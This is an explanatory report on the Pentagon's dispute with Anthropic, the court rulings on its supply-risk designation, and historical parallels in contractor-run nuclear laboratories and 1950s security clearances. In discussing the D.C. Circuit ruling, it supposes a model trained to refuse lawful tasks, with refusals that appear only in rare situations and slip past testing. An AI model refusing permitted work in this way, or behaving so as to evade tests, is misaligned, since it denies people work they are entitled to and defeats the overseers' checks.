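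Hegseth had 90 days to revise the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, and the White House was to issue a classified annex in the same period. So a company that accepts "all lawful uses" may be agreeing to rules that officials can later change, partly in secret. The department could reply that every military supplier accepts this, since a company that sells trucks to the Army does not approve changes in the rules of war. The comparison is weaker for AI because an AI system, unlike a truck, might choose targets.

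### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon had used two laws against Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts on March 9. The California case concerned a 2010 law against supply-chain risks in national security systems. The law defines such a risk as the danger that "an adversary" will sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert it. Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27.

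Lin held that Anthropic did not fit this definition. The government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could access deployed models, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic. In his memorandum, Michael had based this distrust mainly on the company's behaviour in the press, so Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment. She also found that Hegseth had no power under the 2010 law to ban contractors from all business with the company. But she accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier.

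The other case went directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, under a 2018 law on the security of federal purchasing. In April the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed the military's needs during the war with Iran against what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of its supplier could be enough to establish a risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

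On September 25, Judges Katsas and Rao ruled for the Pentagon, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The majority's main reasoning, as quoted at length on the little-known site Bot Mutiny, starts from the 2018 law, which covers the risk that "any person" will "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority decided that the law does not require bad intentions, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

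Anthropic had argued that it could not alter a deployed model. The majority replied that the Pentagon would need new versions, and that Anthropic would shape the behaviour of each one in training. This is a serious argument, because a company could train a future model to refuse some lawful military task, and tests might miss a refusal that occurred only in rare situations. But the same risk applies to models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. Lin had also noted that nothing in the government's record explained why its tests of each new model would fail to catch such problems.

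Henderson read "manipulate" more narrowly. The word appears in the law next to words such as "sabotage", so she thought it required deception or subversion, but Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. She warned that the company that replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between agreeing to the secretary's demands and risking a designation.

The two rulings only partly conflict. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower 2010 law. Both courts could be right that the 2018 law covers honest disagreements over a product's use and the 2010 law does not. On free speech, however, they drew opposite conclusions from the same events. Lin believed the government had wanted to make an example of a critic, while the D.C. Circuit majority believed the Pentagon had simply excluded a company that rejected an essential term.

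Lin's explanation fits the evidence better for the measures of February 27. A contract dispute does not explain why Hegseth wanted to stop companies from using Claude for work unrelated to the military, or why the president called Anthropic's staff "Leftwing nut jobs". The D.C. Circuit's explanation is more convincing for the narrower decision to remove Claude from the Pentagon's own systems, because the department had wanted the same term from every AI supplier and might well have replaced one that quietly refused it.

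On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending on November 20. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, complained similarly about uncertainty for contractors in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, but they show that the full court sometimes disagrees with such panels.

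### How much the money matters

Anthropic's 2025 agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, or an average of at most $100 million a year. In August 2025, the company reported revenue at a rate of more than $5 billion a year, so the agreement could have provided no more than about 2% of it. By February 2026 the reported rate was $14 billion, and $100 million would have been about 0.7% of that. Google's award, at the full $200 million, would have been less than 0.06% of the 2024 revenue of its parent company, Alphabet, which was about $350 billion.

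Even these percentages are too high if the Pentagon spent less than the maximum. It initially committed only about $2 million of OpenAI's $200 million, according to its award notice. In the late 1950s, by contrast, the federal government paid for nearly a quarter of the semiconductor industry's research and bought more than a third of its output.

The direct awards leave out sales through other companies, such as Palantir. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". If that means at least $2 billion, the possible loss was at least twenty times the yearly maximum of the 2025 agreement. Anthropic had a strong incentive to emphasise the damage, and its estimate included losses from customers who might leave because they feared trouble with the government. More than a hundred business customers had contacted it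 with such worries. The estimate still suggests that the government can influence an AI company far more by threatening its relations with other customers than by paying it.

The Signal Corps had influence over transistors partly because civilian demand was still small, whereas AI companies already have a huge civilian market. Memorandum 11 directs agencies to start with commercial or open-source systems and adapt them, and allows them to build their own where those are unsuitable. Claude Gov, an example of such adaptation, shows that a company will adjust a product for the military, but not that military money changed the direction of the research behind it.

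The memorandum asks agencies to prioritize research on making AI reliable, steerable and controllable. If companies receive funding for this research, its effect may be hard to trace, because they want the same qualities for civilian customers. Bell likewise wanted small, fast transistors for its own telephone network.

Military pressure is more likely to affect what companies train their models to refuse. In court, the government said it feared Anthropic might secretly alter a model to reflect the company's "moral and policy judgments". A supplier that wants to avoid the same accusation could remove some refusals from its government models, or from all its models if separate versions are expensive to maintain. There is no public evidence that OpenAI or Google has done this. But a company could do it without a new contract or extra money, so the change would not appear in budget figures.

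### What companies can still publish

Bell's engineers published extensively on the transistors they developed partly with military money, but left out many of the uses. The evidence about AI companies mostly concerns public debate. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told the California court that the measures against Anthropic threatened to "chill open deliberation" about the technology's risks, and the government did not dispute that the measures would discourage an ordinary person from speaking. In the findings on this point, Lin did not name any research paper that a company withheld or delayed. No such case is publicly documented, though outsiders would find it hard to notice if someone quietly dropped a paper.

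Anthropic regularly publishes studies of how AI affects society, but the technical arrangements for Claude Gov prevent it from seeing what military users ask the model. It therefore could not include those requests in a study of how people use its models, even if no official objected. Unlike Bell's engineers, who knew about the military uses they had to leave out, Anthropic may not know about the equivalent uses of its own model.

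The dispute also affected the nuclear weapons programme. In early March, the National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause any work it funded that used Anthropic's models, and sent the company stop-work orders. The agency owns the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons and pays private contractors to run them.

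## Companies that ran government-owned laboratories

During the Second World War, the Army needed plants and laboratories to make atomic bombs but had nobody to run them. It built and owned the sites and paid industrial companies to operate them, and the Atomic Energy Commission took over this arrangement in January 1947. Bell Labs owned the transistor, so officials could only try to influence what the company did with it. At a contractor-operated laboratory, the government controlled the results from the start, and the question was how much of them the company could use in its own business.

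These were the main companies at three of the sites:

| Site | Company | Period | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanford, Washington | DuPont | 1942–1946 | Built and ran reactors and plants to make plutonium |
| Hanford | General Electric | 1946 to mid-1960s | Ran and expanded them |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Tennessee Eastman | 1943–1947 | Separated uranium at the Y-12 plant |
| Oak Ridge | Monsanto | 1945–1948 | Ran Clinton Laboratories, a research centre |
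| Oak Ridge | Union Carbide | 1943–1984 | Ran the K-25 uranium plant, and later Y-12 and the laboratory |
| Sandia, New Mexico | Western Electric | 1949–1993 | Engineered the non-nuclear parts of bombs |

### What the Sandia contract said

*Contracting in the National Interest* (Furman, 1988), a history that Sandia published, details the terms of Western Electric's contract. The government owned the buildings and furniture. Western Electric, an AT&T subsidiary, set up Sandia Corporation with $1,000, the legal minimum, which the new company put into savings bonds. According to a story told at the laboratory, in 1979 staff showed a visiting US marshal a box containing a bond and told him it was everything the corporation owned.

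Sandia Corporation employed the staff. When it took over on November 1, 1949, only 14 of the 1,742 people there came from AT&T's companies, but they and their successors held many of the top jobs. The Commission decided what it needed, and the company had a good deal of freedom in how to do the work. Fred Lack of Western Electric had rejected a detailed draft of the contract and insisted that it simply require "good industrial practices".

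Western Electric recovered its costs but took no fee. General James McCormack, who ran the Commission's weapons division, wanted to pay a fee so that the Commission could criticise the company and hold it accountable for blunders. Lack refused, arguing that a company working without a fee should be free to run the laboratory its own way.

The government also accepted almost all the liability, even for accidents caused by the company's negligence. The main exception was wilful misconduct or bad faith by the corporation's senior officers. Western Electric's lawyers had worried that a limit on the Commission's spending might also limit this protection, making it useless after a nuclear disaster. The Comptroller General, who oversaw federal spending, ruled that the spending limit would not reduce the protection.

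If a Sandia engineer invented a better switch for a bomb's firing circuit, the company had to tell the Commission everything about it, and the Commission decided whether to apply for a patent and who would own it. If the government took the patent, AT&T could use the switch in its telephone exchanges but could not stop a competitor from getting a licence too. The Commission could also demand every drawing, letter and account book from the project. If a paper about the switch contained secret nuclear information (Restricted Data), only the Commission could release it.

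These controls also applied to basic science at the Commission's laboratories. According to *Atomic Shield*, Hewlett and Duncan's official history of the Commission, the physicist Enrico Fermi complained in 1947 that scientists had to write down new ideas and get them declassified before discussing them with colleagues.

### DuPont and General Electric at Hanford

In the autumn of 1942 General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, asked DuPont to design, build and run the plants that would make plutonium. DuPont made explosives and chemicals and was used to building its own factories, but it knew nothing about nuclear reactors and was short of technical staff. Its engineers reviewed the research for a week and concluded that regular production in 1945 was possible but unlikely. Groves told the company that President Roosevelt considered the project of the utmost importance. "It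 became a question of patriotic duty," the DuPont manager Crawford Greenewalt recalled, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History.

Critics had called DuPont a "merchant of death" because of its munitions business in the First World War, and its managers wanted to avoid the same accusation again. According to the Department of Energy's *DuPont Company*, the company therefore limited its fee to one dollar. The government got all patent rights and covered any losses. DuPont insisted on complete control of the work, which suited Groves because it saved him from coordinating companies and university scientists.

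DuPont had said from the start that it would not stay in the atomic weapons business. In September 1945 it asked Groves to find a replacement and promised to remain only until October 31, 1946. The Secretary of War pleaded with the company to stay, but it declined. General Electric took over in September 1946.

DuPont left with more experience of building plutonium reactors than any other company, and in 1950 the Commission asked it to build new ones at Savannah River in South Carolina. Greenewalt, by then DuPont's president, wanted full responsibility and a letter from President Truman confirming the project's importance to national security. Although DuPont had wanted to leave after the war, it made bomb material at Savannah River for decades and stayed there until April 1989.

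General Electric was more interested in nuclear power than in Hanford. As part of the deal, the government agreed to pay for a laboratory at Knolls, near the company's headquarters in Schenectady, New York. Time reported that it would cost $20 million, work closely with General Electric's own new research laboratory and mainly develop atomic power for peaceful purposes.

General Electric could not set the research programme at Knolls. In April 1947 the Commission rejected the company's plan to spend $36 million on the laboratory and limited it to $20 million. It told General Electric to concentrate on new reactors at Hanford and on a process for recovering uranium as well as plutonium from used fuel. The company also had to give up a particle accelerator that the government had already approved, because the Commission wanted universities to do the unclassified basic research.

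General Electric was slow to comply. When Walter Williams, the Commission's director of production, visited Hanford that July, he found "an air of complacency about the whole place". Hewlett and Duncan report that the Commission's local staff were reluctant to push a company that had never been enthusiastic about Hanford. The cost contract probably contributed too, since the company risked little of its own money if the work was late.

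Even so, General Electric and the Commission extended the contract for Hanford and Knolls to June 1956, according to Physics Today's *Plutonium Production* (1951). General Electric decided to leave Hanford in 1964. By then the Commission had met the military's requirements for nuclear weapons, and General Electric was selling its own power reactors, so the company probably had less to learn at Hanford.

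The Commission split the site among several contractors. According to Physics Today's *Reorganization at Hanford*, the Commission wanted a nonprofit organisation to run the laboratories and attract research from private companies and other agencies. It chose the Battelle Memorial Institute. In April 1965 the Commission hired Douglas United Nuclear to run the reactors. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *A Historic Context of RTL's Contributions* says Douglas United Nuclear also had to set up a fund to help local small businesses.

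### The releases that Hanford's neighbours did not know about

To extract plutonium, Hanford's operators dissolved used reactor fuel in acid. This released radioactive iodine-131 through the chimneys. The iodine settled on pasture, got into cows' milk and collected in the thyroid glands of people who drank the milk, especially children.

Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so the operators could let most of it decay by storing the fuel before dissolving it. A quarter remains after 16 days, and less than 0.05% after 90 days. During the war, the rush to make plutonium left little time for storage, and the largest releases came in 1945, while DuPont was in charge.

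In December 1949 General Electric's staff at Hanford dissolved fuel that had cooled for only about 16 days, because the Air Force wanted to test ways of detecting Soviet plutonium plants from the air. The experiment, called the Green Run, released roughly 8,000 curies of iodine-131 (a curie is a unit of radioactivity), about 1% of what Hanford released in its early years.

In April 1947, according to Hewlett and Duncan, the Commission planned to hire other contractors to control the radioactivity in the gas from the chimneys. The same month its chairman, David Lilienthal, told newspaper editors at a dinner that officials should not make the important decisions about atomic energy in secret. But people living downwind did not learn the scale of the releases until 1986, when the Department of Energy published thousands of pages of Hanford's records under public pressure.

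If families had known about the large releases of radioactive iodine, they could have stopped giving their children fresh local milk for a few weeks after each one. Independent doctors could also have measured the iodine in people's thyroids at the time. Instead, federal researchers had to estimate the doses decades later, partly by asking how much milk people had drunk as children. They found no link between the estimated doses and thyroid disease, but the estimates were so uncertain that the researchers could have missed a small effect.

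Secrecy also protected the Commission and its contractors from outside pressure. The Commission set the production targets, judged the risks and controlled the records. General Electric had little reason to fear lawsuits from people who did not know about the releases. When residents sued DuPont, General Electric and others in the 1990s, the government's promise to cover liabilities protected the companies. The records of such work can still be incomplete. The National Archives' *RG 326*, a guide to the Commission's Oak Ridge contract files, warns of significant gaps where officials removed material during declassification.

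### Three companies at Oak Ridge

Tennessee Eastman, a subsidiary of the camera company Eastman Kodak, ran the Y-12 plant, which used magnets to separate the lighter uranium needed for bombs from the heavier kind. The National Park Service says the plant employed 22,000 people at its peak, including many young women just out of high school. Unlike DuPont, Tennessee Eastman took an ordinary fee of $22,500 a month plus a payment for each "racetrack", an oval group of separating machines. Groves shut down the plant's first-stage racetracks soon after the war, according to the Department of Energy, and the company left in 1947, by which time it had little more to learn from a process the government was abandoning.

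The chemical company Monsanto took over Clinton Laboratories in July 1945 and hoped to develop reactors there. In the spring of 1947 the Commission offered to extend its contract but wanted to build the laboratory's most promising reactor somewhere else. Monsanto said it would not stay without the reactor, and the Commission gave in the same day. Two days later the company demanded that the reactor be in Dayton or St. Louis, close to its own laboratories. The Commission refused, and on May 22 Monsanto announced that it would withdraw.

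The Commission chose the University of Chicago as the next operator of the Oak Ridge laboratory, but at least six candidates turned down or failed to get the job of director. By early December the university had not requested any security clearances. A strike had also nearly shut down K-25, the neighbouring uranium plant that Union Carbide ran. Rival unions represented the workers at the plant and the laboratory, and each union tried to win better terms than the other. Union Carbide offered to take over the laboratory to bring labour peace to Oak Ridge, and the Commission dropped Chicago two days after Christmas. At a New Year's Eve party, the scientists sang a bitter song called "1947 B.C.", for "Before Carbide".

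Monsanto stayed on until Union Carbide took over in March 1948. The laboratory survived the change because the government owned the equipment and most of the scientists stayed, but it had spent much of a year without clear direction.

Union Carbide remained at Oak Ridge until 1984, and its work there gave its employees experience that few other companies could match. For example, Clarence Larson directed the laboratory from 1950 to 1955, became a Union Carbide executive and later joined the Atomic Energy Commission.

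### Why AT&T accepted Sandia

Sandia began as a branch of Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. In 1947 it occupied about a dozen ramshackle wooden buildings and a few newer ones. The University of California, which ran both sites, did not think a university should do ordnance work in peacetime. Sandia Lab News (1974) reports that the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers also wanted a new operator and strongly preferred the Bell System (AT&T and its companies).

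On May 13, 1949, Truman wrote to AT&T's president, Leroy Wilson, that the company had an opportunity to render "an exceptional service in the national interest" by running Sandia (Truman 1949). Lilienthal had asked for the letter and supplied the drafts. When he visited Wilson on May 30, Wilson raised the antitrust suit that the Department of Justice had filed in January. The suit sought to break up the combination of research, engineering and manufacturing that made the government want AT&T to run Sandia. Wilson wanted assurance that the government would not use the contract against AT&T in court. He also wanted no profit from the work, and said the company already had plenty of military work.

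On June 6 the Commission's lawyers met Justice Department officials, who saw no antitrust reason to hold up the contract. Lilienthal later discussed the matter with Truman. According to a memorandum in Wilson's files, Lilienthal then hinted that the department had no plans to press the suit. Furman describes this conversation before he describes Wilson's formal acceptance on July 1, but he dates the memorandum August 15. Wilson may have been recording an earlier conversation, or the hint may have come after he accepted but before the companies signed the contract in October.

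Wilson also wanted the record to show that AT&T had not asked for the job. That seems to be true, but people at its Bell Labs were close to the decision. Mervin Kelly had studied Sandia for the Commission and supported moving it to an industrial operator, and Oliver Buckley, the president of Bell Labs, was one of the Commission's scientific advisers in May 1949.

The Justice Department did not drop the suit in return, though AT&T may have expected it to. The department refused even to postpone the case formally, but little happened until 1951. Furman concludes that the company gained little except goodwill. But goodwill was valuable to a company facing a break-up, and the Defense Department later opposed breaking up AT&T partly because of the company's work at Sandia.

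AT&T ran Sandia for almost 44 years, through Western Electric and its successor, AT&T Technologies. In 1992 it decided not to renew its contract, which ended the following September. Contractors had originally kept the laboratories free of government salary scales and purchasing rules, but officials had begun to supervise the work more closely, according to the Los Angeles Times article *AT&T to Quit as Manager of Weapons Lab*. AT&T also had less reason to do the government a favour after 1984, when it gave up its local telephone monopolies. A subsidiary of Martin Marietta took over, and a Honeywell subsidiary has run Sandia since 2017, according to Sandia Lab News' *Timeline shows key negotiations that launched Sandia Lab* (2019).

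### Keeping secret work separate

DuPont put its plutonium work in a separate division called TNX, partly for security. AT&T also kept its business interests separate from Sandia. Until 1983, its contract barred it from profiting from sales to the laboratory, except sales of communications equipment.

These barriers worked better on documents and money than on what people knew. The Sandia contract let Bell lend the laboratory any expert it needed, and about 70 Bell people worked there by April 1953. Engineers who returned to Bell had to leave the drawings behind but kept what they had learned about making parts reliable. Experience also moved from Bell to Sandia. Morgan Sparks, who had helped make the first practical junction transistor at Bell Labs, was president of Sandia from 1972 to 1981.

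Some companies took the work because they expected to use what they learned. General Electric wanted the Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory near its own laboratories for this reason, and Monsanto wanted its reactor near its own laboratories too. When the Atomic Energy Commission's general manager objected to letting a private company control a reactor that other laboratories needed for research, Monsanto's Charles Thomas pointed out that General Electric was getting one. The Commission could keep bomb designs secret under this arrangement, but it could hardly expect General Electric not to use what it had learned about reactors when it designed one to sell.

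### AI models in the national laboratories

AI companies have so far been suppliers and research partners to the national laboratories, which other contractors run. *The classified frontier*, an April 2026 issue of the newsletter Exponential View, reports that in May 2025 an OpenAI representative, accompanied by armed security officers, carried the weights of the company's o3 model into Los Alamos in locked metal briefcases. The staff could not download the model because it was going onto Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network with no internet connection. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* also reports that Los Alamos runs OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado for national security research.

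The Energy Department has since made AI partnerships a general policy. Congress gave the department $150 million through 2026 to develop scientific AI models with industry. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI and the laboratories' computers for research. The next month the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

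CSIS, a Washington think tank, explains why AI companies might want the laboratories as more than customers. The laboratories hold decades of scientific data that nobody has prepared for training AI. Their supercomputers can also simulate nuclear reactions, ageing materials and weapons effects, producing data that exists nowhere else. A model could help design an experiment, a supercomputer could run it, and the results could train a better model. For an AI company running short of good training data, access to these resources could be as attractive as Knolls was to General Electric.

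Ownership could also be hard to determine. A company that trained a model on a laboratory's unclassified data might use the improved model in its commercial products. If the training data included nuclear secrets, the new weights could contain them too, and the company could not lawfully take those weights back to its own systems. The Sandia contract would have given the government control over any resulting invention, but it did not have to cover a company's existing product that had absorbed government secrets.

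CSIS is mainly concerned about spies. A hacker who could not get into a weapons laboratory might instead attack a less secure company with access to the laboratory's data. If someone broke into a shared system only to steal a commercial AI model, American officials might mistake this for spying on nuclear weapons and retaliate more strongly. CSIS recommends strictly checking the identity of anyone who accesses shared data and keeping the most sensitive data inside the laboratories.

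### Proposals for more government control

The Cairo Review's 2026 essay *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that the government can take control of AI companies gradually without buying or seizing them. The government could first require companies to report on their models and computing centres, then require permission for some training runs and releases. Later, it could have companies develop some models in secure facilities and give the government priority in a crisis. The essay predicts outright nationalisation only if these measures fail or a crisis makes them seem inadequate.

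Some American politicians have raised the possibility of government ownership of AI companies. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). The Cairo Review describes this as contingency planning. In early June 2026 Trump expressed interest in public ownership stakes in leading AI companies, and the government already has a stake in the chipmaker Intel. A stake would not by itself make a company's research secret, though a large one could give officials more influence over its managers.

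According to the essay, the most likely result is something like the existing defence industry, with private owners, cleared staff, classified projects and a government that depends on the companies. A full takeover would raise difficult questions about compensation, liability and the constitution. The companies are also tied into cloud computing, energy and consumer businesses that the government probably does not want to run. A nationalised laboratory could also fall behind if its best researchers left, even if the state gave it plenty of computing power. The essay makes this point about China, but it applies to the United States as well.

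### Whether the Sandia contract would suit an AI company

If the Energy Department built a computing centre at Los Alamos and hired Anthropic to train a secret model for finding weaknesses in encryption, much of the Sandia contract could apply. The department would own the building, the computers and the finished weights, pay the costs, accept the liability and decide what to publish. It could keep using the model if Anthropic left.

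However, Anthropic would probably start from one of its commercial models and use training methods developed for its ordinary business. The department would own the secret model, but not the commercial model or the methods used to make it. Anthropic's researchers would also learn which methods worked, and could hardly avoid using that knowledge when they trained the next commercial model. That model might then find the same weaknesses in encryption, even if nobody had copied any secret files.

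AT&T had less of this problem because it did not sell bombs. General Electric, which ran Knolls, is a closer comparison. It wanted to sell reactors and repeatedly disagreed with the Commission about how much of the laboratory's work should serve its commercial plans. The overlap with commercial work is even greater for an AI company. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, found their secret cryptographic weaknesses while testing new models, without a separate weapons programme.

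To protect such abilities reliably, the government would have to control the company's main models as well as a separate secret one. The old terms would then be much harder to apply. AT&T could run Sandia without a fee because it earned its money from telephones, but an AI company that gave up the profits from its best models would have little other income. The $150 million that Congress provided for AI work with the laboratories is about 1% of the annualized revenue that Anthropic reported in February 2026. The government would have to pay far more, or let the company keep selling models and accept some risk that their abilities would spread.

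A promise to cover all liabilities would also be riskier. At Sandia it covered one laboratory, but a commercial model can have millions of users, and a company that did not have to pay for its mistakes might take less care. Outsiders can at least test a public model and report what goes wrong, which they could not do with a secret one. Hanford's neighbours waited more than 35 years to learn about the Green Run.

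Changing the operator of an AI laboratory would also be harder. General Electric could take over Hanford because the reactors and most of the staff stayed where they were. The government could keep a copy of a model's weights, but the weights would soon be out of date, and training a successor would require the people who knew how.

A contractor-operated laboratory therefore makes more sense for a specialised government model than for an entire AI company. It could protect a model trained on nuclear secrets, for example, because the company would not train its commercial models on that data. The company would still have to divide its researchers between public and secret work or let some do both, and only people the government cleared could do the secret work.

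## Clearances and loyalty tests for company scientists

A company that signed a classified contract could let only cleared employees see the secret parts of the work. A security clearance is official permission to see classified information, and the armed services could refuse or revoke it. The services could therefore cause an engineer to lose his job at a private company. In the 1950s the system covered roughly three million people in industry, according to estimates cited in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Greene v. McElroy* (1959). The case concerned William Greene, an aeronautical engineer, and the Court's opinion describes in detail how officials decided whom to trust.

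### From the contract to the review board

Before the Second World War, officials checked people in private defence plants only sporadically. During the war, the War Department set up a programme to remove spies and saboteurs. Under a 1946 pamphlet signed by Dwight Eisenhower, then the Army's chief of staff, the Army or Navy could demand a worker's immediate removal from a project without revealing its evidence. The same year, the War Department began requiring secrecy agreements from contractors, who needed its consent before showing an employee anything Secret or Top Secret.

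Greene's employer, the Engineering and Research Corporation (ERCO) of Maryland, signed a security agreement in 1951 for a classified Navy project. ERCO promised to follow the Pentagon's security manual, which required contractors to bar from their military work areas anyone a service secretary named in writing. According to the manual, exclusion "does not imply the dismissal" of the employee, but a company that did mostly military work might have no other job to offer.

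Investigators from the FBI and other agencies interviewed people who knew the employee and wrote reports. A Personnel Security Board, with one member from each service, then decided whether to grant, refuse or revoke the clearance. From 1949 an employee could appeal to the four-member Industrial Employment Review Board, which held hearings. The Secretary of Defense abolished both boards in March 1953 and replaced them with regional boards, each with a screening division and an appeal division. In 1955 he added a national board to review the regional boards' decisions.

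By 1954 the boards asked whether a clearance was "clearly consistent with the interests of national security", so any serious doubt counted against the employee. That doubt could be about the employee's friends, spouse, reading or membership of organisations that officials considered subversive, and the boards did not need evidence that the employee had mishandled a secret.

The employee could attend the hearing with a lawyer and call witnesses, but could not read the investigators' reports or learn who had supplied the information. The government argued that people would stop talking to investigators if it revealed their names. Board members usually did not know the names either, and relied on an investigator's summary. In 1955 Jerome Fenton, who directed the Pentagon's programme, agreed before a Senate subcommittee that such reports could contain second-, third- or even fourth-hand hearsay.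 Under the 1955 rules, the employer learned only the decision, unless the employee asked in writing for the company to see the reasons.

### The case against William Greene

Greene joined ERCO in 1937 as a junior engineer and became its vice president and general manager. He designed a rocket launcher that the Navy used for years. The military cleared him three times in 1949 and 1950, twice for Top Secret. In November 1951 the Personnel Security Board warned ERCO that he was putting the company's clearances in jeopardy, and it revoked his clearance the next month.

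The accusations concerned the years from 1942 to 1947, when Greene was married to his first wife, whom the government called an ardent Communist. The couple had kept the *Daily Worker* and *Das Kapital* at home. Greene had belonged to a bookshop association on the Attorney General's list of subversive groups. He had put about $1,000 into a radio station whose news supposedly followed the Communist line, but he said he liked its classical music. He and several Supreme Court justices had gone to a dinner held by an alleged Communist front. The most serious charge was that he had associated with Soviet officers and with people the government had identified as spies. ERCO's executives testified that Greene had met the officers to sell them the company's products.

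In January 1952 the Industrial Employment Review Board heard Greene and restored his access to Secret work. Fifteen months later, when the board no longer existed, the Secretary of the Navy reviewed the file and told ERCO to bar Greene from the plant, without giving him a hearing. When ERCO asked for a meeting, the Navy replied that further discussion would "serve no useful purpose". ERCO had no work for Greene, its general manager, if he could not enter the plant, so it let him go.

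Greene got a second hearing in April 1954, a year after he had lost his job. The regional board read him remarks that unnamed friends had supposedly made about his politics. It asked his witnesses whether his former wife's house was dirty and whether she received dinner guests in overalls. The board ruled against him and refused to explain its findings. In March 1956 he received a summary, which included the new accusation that his testimony was of doubtful credibility.

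Greene had earned $18,000 a year at ERCO. No aircraft company could use him without a clearance, so he took a job as a draftsman with an architectural firm for $4,400. By the 1954 hearing he was making $4,700.

### What the Supreme Court did and did not decide

Eight of the nine justices ruled for Greene in June 1959, on a narrow ground. Chief Justice Earl Warren wrote that neither the president nor Congress had explicitly authorised the Defense Department to take away someone's livelihood on the word of accusers they could not question. The government had cited the executive orders on classification, two laws from 1947 and congressional appropriations for the lost wages of employees who were later cleared. None of these mentioned hearings based on secret testimony.

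The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that the department could run a clearance programme as long as employees could confront and cross-examine the witnesses against them. It did not decide whether hearings like Greene's violated the Constitution or whether the president could authorise them without Congress, and it did not say that he deserved a clearance. Warren explained at length that confrontation mattered because an unseen witness might have a poor memory or a grudge. Justice John Harlan agreed with the result but complained that Warren had discussed the constitutional question he claimed to leave open.

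Justice Tom Clark, the only dissenter, argued that nobody has a right to the government's secrets. The Navy had given Greene access for its own benefit, and Greene knew that ERCO's contract let the Navy exclude people. Clark also pointed out that defence secretaries had reported on the programme to presidents for years and that Congress had printed the rules. He was right that the programme was no secret, but the rules had appeared without comment in a 354-page compilation requested by one senator, which is weak evidence that Congress had considered and approved them.

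Greene then sought his lost pay. The Defense Department wanted him to show first that he would currently qualify for a clearance, although his new job did not require one. Almost eleven years after ERCO let him go, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Greene v. United States* (1964) that he was entitled to compensation without showing this.

The protection did not cover everyone on a military site. In 1961 the Court let a commander bar a cafeteria cook, without a hearing, from the government building where she worked. Annenberg Classroom's *Government Employment Can Be Denied Without Hearing* explains that Congress had given commanders wide authority over the safety of such buildings.

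### The rules after 1960

The Court had left the president free to supply the missing authority, and Eisenhower did so within eight months by issuing Executive Order 10865 on February 20, 1960. The order gave an employee a written statement of reasons, time to prepare a defence, and a hearing with a lawyer. A final decision against him had to state the finding on each accusation. The decision was formally about the national interest and not his loyalty, but a future employer might still have taken it as a finding of disloyalty.

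The order also let employees cross-examine people who had made disputed statements about them. The two main exceptions were confidential informants who gathered intelligence for the government, and witnesses who could not appear because of death, illness or another cause that the department head considered sufficient. If the department relied on a witness the employee could not cross-examine, it had to give the employee a summary of the statement, and only the department head could make the final decision to refuse the clearance. The head could also skip the whole procedure if national security required it, and nobody could overrule that decision.

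Under these rules, Greene could probably have questioned some of the old friends who had talked about his politics, since they do not seem to have been professional informants. But the Defense Department could invite witnesses, not subpoena them, and if a friend had refused to come, the Secretary of Defense might still have accepted the friend's statement. The order also kept a demanding standard, under which officials could clear a person only if this was "clearly consistent with the national interest". Greene would have had a better chance to answer the evidence, but he would still have needed to overcome the board's doubts.

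### Fort Monmouth

While Greene waited for his second hearing, the Army was suspending engineers at the Signal Corps laboratories at Fort Monmouth, New Jersey. These engineers were government employees under separate rules, but they faced similar accusations. Senator Joseph McCarthy opened an inquiry there on August 31, 1953. He wanted to show that a spy ring run by Julius Rosenberg, a former Signal Corps engineer executed that June, was still active in the laboratories.

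The Army began suspending employees at Fort Monmouth before McCarthy's investigation, though he got much of the publicity. TIME's *Toward a McCarthaginian Peace* reported that the Signal Corps had already suspended 33 employees for reasons unrelated to his investigation, and that he called only one of them to testify. The base commander, General Kirke Lawton, had tightened security and criticised what he saw as "communist universities", including Harvard and MIT. The accused never faced their accusers, and the grounds for suspension included going to a benefit rally for Russian children and belonging to a suspect union branch, according to Monmouth Timeline's *Tail Gunner Joe Sets His Sights on Fort Monmouth*.

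The Army eventually suspended 42 people, most of them engineers. It reinstated 40 with back pay, the last six in 1958, and the other two resigned. Some counts from the time are lower because some people returned to work before others were suspended. In April 1954, for example, The Harvard Crimson's *Yale Man Claims Monmouth Case Handled Unfairly* counted 21 people under suspension. Another 24 had kept their jobs but lost their clearances, and John Phelps, a Yale instructor who had studied the cases, said they formed a "so-called leper colony".

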